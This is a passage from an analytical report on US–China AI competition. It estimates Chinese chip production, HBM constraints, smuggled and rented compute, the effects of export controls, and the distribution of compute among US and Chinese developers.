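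These figures overstate the Chinese side's research money in one respect, because they count all revenue as available for research. At Z.ai's margin of 26 cents on the dollar, the $17 billion gain in the high case would leave about $4.5 billion after serving costs. Serving all those customers would also take chips that Chinese developers are short of. In another respect the figures are too low, because investors might give a fast-growing developer several times its new revenue. Customers may also use more tokens if they are cheaper, which would raise p.

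The calculation also keeps the American budget fixed, but at October's pace, Anthropic would replace the $44 billion in less than five months. It would still have had more money without the ban.

### What chip controls do to Nvidia and Huawei

The revenue lost to chip controls is Nvidia's, so x in the formula does not apply. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia sold $17.1 billion of products in China and Hong Kong, 13% of its revenue, according to its annual accounts. That was its last full year before the US government began requiring licences, in April 2025, for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Because of the requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use.

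Nvidia loses less than the value of its missing Chinese sales as long as it can sell the same production elsewhere. Chinese policy is also partly responsible for those missing sales. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, after the US government approved limited exports of the better H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it so that they would buy Chinese chips instead.

Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, benefits from both governments' policies. Critics of chip controls argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market, which provides money and customer experience it can use to build better chips. The sums are large compared with those for AI models. If Chinese chipmakers had taken over all of Nvidia's $17.1 billion, they would have gained about as much as Chinese model developers would in the high case above. But Huawei can sell only the chips it can get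 made, so for now its gain depends more on production than on how many customers Nvidia leaves behind.

The reply is that selling American chips to China helps the companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot or Alibaba can use the chips they buy to develop a new model within months, whereas Huawei has to spend its extra revenue on chip design and new factories before Chinese developers benefit. In the parity formula, better access to chips raises m. With the August run rates and d = 1, US developers could lose $69 billion before budgets were equal if m = 0.5, but only $51 billion if m = 1.

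For catch-up in the next year or two, the reply is the stronger argument. Over a longer period, which argument is stronger depends on whether Huawei would have lacked money without the controls. That seems doubtful, given that the Chinese state invests heavily in chips and Beijing was willing to turn away the H200.

### The case for and against model controls

Opponents of model controls are concerned with more than revenue. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and companies learn from every sudden cut-off that depending on American AI is risky. Singapore has built its national model on Qwen, and developers in the United Arab Emirates have built K2-Think on it. Programmers who write tools for such models make them easier for the next customer to choose.

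This kind of influence can grow without raising any money for training, because Qwen's weights are free to download. The argument about standards can therefore hold even if d is very low, and the June order could have harmed American developers' position abroad without helping Chinese developers catch up.

A ban based on nationality also slows the American developers' own research. Anthropic's foreign employees had no access to its two best models for two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading US developers were born abroad, though some of them are no longer foreign nationals.

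Supporters of controls want to keep dangerous abilities and useful training material away from rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile state real advantages if its safeguards failed. Controls can delay that, but probably not for long, because open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about half a year at hacking, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

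Preventing distillation is a better reason to restrict access, but it supports blocking particular customers, not all foreign ones. Customers whom Anthropic found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation, so distillers can account for only part of it, though some distillers may have gone undetected. Removing every flagged customer would still cost Anthropic much less than losing its foreign customers, who bring in a third of its revenue.

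## AI chips made in China

As long as Chinese factories cannot make many more chips, extra money from customers or investors mostly raises the price. For example, if factories can make 1 million chips and buyers have $20 billion to spend on them, the price settles around $20,000 per chip. If the buyers' budget grows to $30 billion, the price rises to $30,000 and they still get 1 million chips.

Chinese AI chip prices rose in 2026. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, up 20 to 50% from two months earlier, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The cheaper Ascend 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The increases reflected both demand and much higher prices for the memory in these chips.

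Money still influences who gets the chips. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and diverted some it had meant to use itself. A developer with a windfall could outbid its Chinese rivals, and only one developer has to catch up for there to be parity. But China's total supply of chips would stay the same, so that developer's Chinese rivals would have fewer.

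### From silicon to a working chip

An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of memory beside them. Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to print the logic dies. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the most advanced printing machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to draw fine features, which is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistor density to stay about twice SMIC's through 2030.

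Defects matter more on large dies. If they fall at random, the share of dies that work (the yield) is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C would work, and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the 950. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, although a smaller die does less arithmetic. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yields as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

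Controls also stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese companies. Huawei got around this in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, and many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, where 15 chip companies are competing for limited capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC could give AI chips a larger share of its capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that only a small part went to Ascend dies in 2025 because phone chips were better business.

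High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. HBM stacks memory dies on top of each other to feed data to a chip's logic very quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market, and US controls have restricted their sales to China since December 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks shortly before the controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Smuggled HBM costs several times the normal price.

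The main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, the company has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, and could mass-produce it in 2027. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that as of late November, no Chinese company made HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a source it had not named. Export controls also cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections through an HBM stack.

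CXMT does not seem short of money. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times that of a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). It mostly makes ordinary memory, which is also scarce and therefore profitable, so it has less reason to switch to HBM quickly.

Packaging joins the logic dies and memory into one chip. Export controls block little at this step, since Chinese companies can still import most of the machines that align and bond the pieces. Firms such as JCET also have decades of packaging experience. Huawei's plans depend on packaging because it wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950, but SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to transistor density. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mainly from larger dies or more dies per chip. Larger packages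 fail more often, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

The finished chip also needs good software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, crashes often and has poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Export controls may help Huawei improve CANN, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips find CANN's faults and have a strong reason to help fix them.

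### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a model of Huawei's production that starts from the memory available for each type of chip. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory that CXMT can already make in large amounts.
- 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
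- 80,000 are 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026.

The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same on-paper performance. The H100 dates from 2022. A 950 of either type counts as about 0.51 H100e and a 910C as about 0.76:

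1.07 million × 0.51 + 0.43 million × 0.76 ≈ 0.87 million H100e

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e, or 3.9 each, compared with 0.59 for the average Ascend. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is therefore:

(1.5 / 5.9) × (0.59 / 3.9) = 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 3.8%

The figure of 1.5 million looks somewhat high given shipments so far. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Global Times, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is possible because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. If second-half shipments only matched the first half's, Huawei's share would be about 3%. Including other Chinese chipmakers would not change the result much, since Epoch AI attributes about 80% of the AI compute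 they and Huawei produce to Huawei.

For later years, Epoch AI's main projection includes only chips with Chinese HBM.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 0.88 million H100e | 3.8% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 0.12 million | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
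| 2030, Chinese HBM only, with very fast growth | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 2028 projection assumes that CXMT raises its monthly HBM wafer starts from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, and that Huawei gets 65% of the resulting memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, giving it nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Huawei is still about 100 times behind.

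If smuggling gave Huawei eleven times its Chinese supply of HBM, it would have about as much HBM as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth of the compute. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

Chips without HBM could raise the 2028 figure. If Huawei still made 750,000 of them that year, with twice the 950PR's performance, they would add about 0.76 million H100e and bring its share to just under 2%. Nvidia's share could also change, because the memory and speed of its 2028 chips are uncertain. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap is more than twentyfold through 2028.

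The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei's Ascend 980 performs 16 quadrillion low-precision (4-bit) calculations a second. Specifications that Inc. Russia reported in December imply about 14.4 quadrillion if the 980, like the 950, is twice as fast at 4-bit as at 8-bit arithmetic. Using that figure would lower the 2030 estimate by a tenth.

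McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also concludes that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia.

### What a dollar buys

For buyers who can choose freely, Ascend chips offer poor value for computation but reasonable value for memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory feeds data to the logic. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The 950DT performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second, compared with the B300's 13,500 trillion. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with the B300's 8,000.

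Huawei's September quote of 250,000 yuan comes to $37,255, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The table includes both prices, though the quote covers a whole card, including its other components.

| | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,255 | B300 at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion calculations per second, per dollar | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
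| Gigabytes of bandwidth per second, per dollar | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

At the lower price, a dollar spent on Huawei's chip buys 3.4 times less arithmetic and the same bandwidth. At the higher price, it buys 6.3 times less arithmetic and about half the bandwidth.

In the parity formula, a cost penalty of 3.4 reduces m, the research compute that a non-US dollar buys, to about 0.29. If that were the only difference between the two sides, US developers would have to lose about $80 billion of revenue before budgets were level, compared with $51 billion at equal prices. A penalty of 6.3 raises the loss to $90 billion.

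But a developer in China cannot get a B300 for $40,000. Second-hand prices there are about eight times the American ones, so a dollar buys less arithmetic performance from Nvidia than from Huawei, even at Huawei's higher price.

Training a model depends mainly on arithmetic, though the chips also have to exchange results constantly. Serving a model has two stages. Reading the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. Writing the answer depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts and reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

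Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300, does eight to ten times as much training work as Huawei's 950DT but only about three times as much serving work. At Epoch AI's prices, the same training would therefore cost four to five times as much on the 950DT, and the same serving about 1.5 times as much.

DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern. It wants at least 160,000 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, not train them, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Those chips could take over work that Nvidia chips do now. They could also be used for some research, because modern training includes a stage in which the model generates many possible answers and learns from the good ones, and generating answers is much like serving users.

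A developer that gained customers from American rivals could serve them on Huawei's Ascend chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training. This is difficult because the Ascend 950DT needs HBM. DeepSeek alone has ordered half as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips, though most have preferred Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

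Meituan's LongCat-2.0, from June 2026, was much larger. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model so far to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, and it trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the compute:

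6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 calculations

If every parameter were active for every token, the total would be 33 times higher. Meituan used more than 50,000 chips. It did not name the maker but said that each chip had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, so Cunningham suspects they were Huawei's old Ascend 910B or something similar. On that assumption, the run took about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, which is a good sign for the reliability of such a large cluster.

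LongCat-2.0 is a decent model but well short of the frontier. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, slightly above GPT-5.5 and almost ten points below Claude Opus 4.8. On independent benchmarks, it performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Cunningham. Meituan's AI team dates only from 2023, so the chips probably don't fully explain the weaker results.

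A model like Kimi K3 would need more than twice as much compute as LongCat-2.0. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete such a model's main training run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while 50,000 GB300s might need only five days. A seven-week run is tolerable, but the slower chips are a bigger disadvantage in the experiments beforehand, where researchers with Nvidia chips could test about ten times as many ideas in the same period. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 950-class chips, available for most of a year, could support the whole project.

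DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of V4's training, but neither company has said which part. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### Cheap power and other reasons for optimism

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in AI chips. People who agree cite China's cheap and plentiful electricity, very large clusters, state support and fast-growing memory industry.

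Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia helps to test the argument about electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its size from satellite images, company disclosures and other data. For example, moving fans on a building's cooling towers suggest that the building is in use. In June 2025 the site had 19,000 H100e in one building. By August 2026 it had three buildings in use, with Ascend 910B and 910C chips totalling 81,000 H100e, 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

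Horinger shows that Huawei can build and run a large site on its own chips. But at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Nvidia ships as much compute in a little over a day as the site contains.

Cheap electricity makes little difference to the total cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 170 megawatts costs about $150 million a year. If the site lasts five years, its capital cost is about $1.3 billion a year, so even free electricity would save only about a tenth of the total. Plentiful electricity lets China run many inefficient chips, but only if it can make enough of them. At Horinger's power use per H100e, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need less than 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates also rely on a report that about 76% of the rack space in the area is occupied, which suggests that chips are harder to get than buildings or power.

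Large clusters are Huawei's most convincing advantage. Nvidia links 72 chips in its standard rack, while Huawei's SuperPoD design links up to 8,192, which lets many weak chips work together on one model. However, data travelling between distant chips must pass through shared parts of the network, where congestion can delay it. The machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, and the full version was due in the fourth quarter.

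Huawei says it has already deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 SuperPoDs. If each had 1,024 chips, they would contain about as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, so many of the SuperPoDs must be smaller. Better networking can get more work out of each chip, but large clusters still use chips from the same limited supply.

State money can cover the losses from low yields and pay for new factories, but lack of money does not seem to be holding the manufacturers back for now. SMIC's third-quarter profit more than doubled, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Subsidies could make more difference towards 2030, once new factories open.

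Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to early 2027, and expects the 960 series to have about twice the 950's computing performance, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). But the 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model. With a fixed supply of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could therefore make only a third as many 960DTs as 950DTs, and their total computing performance would be about a third lower.

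If Chinese factories made twice as much HBM in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, Huawei could produce about 2 million H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. According to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026), Huawei will present its own HBM design in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard, but it has not given a date for mass production or said how many of the stacks work.

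## Foreign chips and China's total compute

Chinese-designed chips provided only about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The rest came from American chips, which Chinese companies bought legally, rented in other countries or got through smugglers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
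| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented or run abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving, and also came to about 2.8 million.

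### Legal purchases and the H200

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed. After a new rule stopped those sales, they bought about 1.5 million H20s, which have about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. By arithmetic speed, these H20s amount to only 224,000 H100 equivalents, which understates their value for serving users because that work also depends on memory bandwidth.

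In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is older than its Blackwell chips but equal to a full H100e. The Commerce Department set the conditions in a January 2026 rule, summarised in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia needed a licence for each sale, could ship China no more than half as many chips as it shipped for use in the United States, and could not take production capacity from American customers. Outside testers in the United States had to check the chips, so Nvidia first had to import them there and pay a 25% tariff. Buyers had to screen their own customers.

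IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the licences allowed about ten Chinese companies up to 100,000 chips each. That total is consistent with IFP's estimate.

Beijing, which preferred companies to use Chinese chips, then blocked the imports. In January it told companies not to buy H200s unless they had to, and on 22 April US Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any to China (Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*). By August Beijing had relented a little, and ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports, however, that Beijing wanted the chips kept in Hong Kong.

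In November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. Even at $37,500 a chip, roughly the unofficial Chinese price a year earlier, the two quarters' sales would cover fewer than 90,000 chips. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported or most of it does not appear in Nvidia's sales to China.

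On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. Chinese companies can still buy weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for serving customers, but Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, according to one source in The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

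### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips will be installed. Renting chips seemed to fall outside this requirement, because they belong to the data centre's owner. Under the Commerce Department's old advice, neither remote use of software nor renting computing capacity counted as an export (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

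The January 2025 rule on model weights also moved the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad into a new worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. Exporters could therefore doubt whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a licence to buy chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but let data centres keep using the chips they had. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips through this loophole. If so, Chinese companies own a good part of the overseas compute that ChinaTalk counts.

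A US rule restricting the rental of chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give Chinese companies access to more compute than about 750 H100s provide. Meituan used more than 50,000 chips to train LongCat-2.0, so the limit rules out large training runs without a licence. The limit applies to the combined compute of linked data centres and includes chips already installed. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

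The department now says its 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But it had lobbied for a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked it. Anyone who challenges the rule in court will probably point this out.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about a million H100e of capacity abroad, but the true amount is unknown. The estimate comes from a simulation that combines plausible sizes for known projects and adds an allowance for unknown ones. The largest source of uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

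The delay in sending data over long distances is an unconvincing reason to doubt that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as one. During training, the chips exchange results mostly with others at the same site, while an engineer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect the finished model. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad seem a more likely obstacle. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, evidently thinks the overseas chips matter. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports him saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

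### How much compute smugglers supplied

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. The median is about a third of the compute in China. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of it.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the compute smuggled into China and averaged them. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 280,000 H100e went missing or were sent on to China. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduced the figure for false allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up to about 530,000, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The second estimate, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much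 each one sells, based on what reporters found, and adds an allowance for deals without a middleman.

The assumed detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess, ranging from 10 to 80%. Averaging the two estimates also produces a narrower range than either had originally. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because both estimates use some of the same cases and press reports, so their errors are related. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk have similar numbers of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, and their totals differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were new and powerful.

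Trade statistics provide a separate check, because both countries normally record a shipment between them. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though trade records also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. In the largest American indictment, $2.5 billion of servers equaled about 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, the gap would be about 180,000 H100e. This figure should not be added to the 660,000, because both may include many of the same chips.

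### The chips behind Kimi K3

In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of breaking export controls and distilling Claude Fable. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). The Chinese side replied that Americans should "respect the facts, discard prejudice" and stop smearing China's AI industry. Schwartz reported in The Information that the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were getting access to advanced American chips.

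Kratsios's word "acquired" could mean that Moonshot bought the servers, in which case the seller needed a licence, or that it rented them, which looked legal at the time. He gave no evidence for either in his post, and his use of "likely" leaves open whether the chips trained K3.

A later study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. This makes the general accusation more believable. But the weights cannot show where the chips were or who owned them, so the study does not distinguish smuggling from renting.

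### National totals and company totals

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI, which combined customs records with estimates of domestic production. These figures count chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. Excluding chips abroad, ChinaTalk's total for China is 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of a world total of 20 million. Including them raises China's share to 14%.

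Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

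OpenAI alone used about as much compute as there was in all of China. Epoch AI has not yet published estimates for Chinese developers.

The compute gap between developers matters more for parity than the gap between countries, because each model comes from one developer. Moonshot cannot train on ByteDance's chips unless ByteDance lets it, and it does not learn the results of ByteDance's failed experiments. National compute would be a better guide to parity if the companies shared both chips and results.

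A rough calculation shows the effect of the division. The five American developers together used 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the world total. If Chinese developers used the same share of the 2.8 million available to China, they would together have about 860,000. The last column of the table shows when OpenAI had as much, assuming its compute grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

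| Developers sharing 860,000 H100e | H100e for each | OpenAI's multiple of that | When OpenAI had as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 143,000 | 12 | Early 2024 |
| 2 | 430,000 | 4 | Early 2025 |
| 1 | 860,000 | 2 | Mid-2025 |

If the compute is split evenly among six developers, each is almost two years behind OpenAI. A single developer with all of it would be about half a year behind. The real split is certainly less even, so the best-supplied Chinese developer, probably ByteDance, should already be closer to OpenAI than the first row indicates.

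### Could China pool its compute?

Beijing can already concentrate compute by deciding which companies may import H200s. In July officials were reportedly considering approving fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training. Split evenly among six companies, that would be about 33,000 each. If one company got them all, it would have 343,000 H100e in the example above instead of 143,000. Beijing could do the same on a larger scale with the chips in Hong Kong.

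Other chips would be harder to pool. Huawei and Nvidia chips use different software, and the rented chips are in several countries, so it would be hard to combine them all for one training run. That matters less for experiments, which use most research compute and can run at separate sites. A bigger problem is that ByteDance and Alibaba need many of their chips to serve their own customers and would be reluctant to give them to a competitor.

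Pooling would also mean relying on one company's judgement. The lead among Chinese developers moved from Moonshot to Z.ai and back within a year, and few people in 2024 would have picked either over the internet giants. If the government had chosen one developer then, it might have denied compute to the companies that later did best. Dividing the compute among two or three developers would reduce that risk and still give each several times as much as an even split among a dozen.

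### What a change in chip controls would do

The fastest way to cut China's compute is to stop it from renting chips abroad. If the November rule ended all such access, the total would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100e, and much of the loss could come within weeks of the February deadline. Licences, exemptions and evasion will make the actual loss smaller. A developer that does most of its training in Southeast Asia could lose nearly all its compute even if the national total fell by only a tenth.

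Other restrictions work more slowly because they don't remove chips that China already has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100e into China in 2025. At that pace, perfect enforcement would keep out about the same amount each year.

The November rule would also limit growth. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. That is 10 to 14% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026, and the same share of that would be 2.4 to 3.3 million, about as much as China's current total supply. Not all of those chips would have gone to Chinese companies, because the rule also requires licences for most other buyers in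 Malaysia and four more countries. Nvidia expects to sell the chips elsewhere.

Looser controls could add compute almost as quickly, at least at first. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing could raise China's total compute by about a fifth as soon as companies installed them. IFP estimated that a million H200s would be four times what China could make in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that they would be only slightly more than one year of Huawei's output.

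Permission to buy Blackwell and Rubin chips would make a much larger difference. If China got its old 13% share of Nvidia's sales, it would receive about 3 million H100e of the 2026 output, enough to double its total in a year, provided Nvidia could supply the chips and Beijing let them in. The H200s in Hong Kong provide only as much compute as Nvidia produces in about ten days. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a single large delivery would soon matter less.

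## Researchers and the spread of methods

Better methods could make up for a shortage of compute, but the leaders usually adopt them too. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* states that a gain in efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the one with more.

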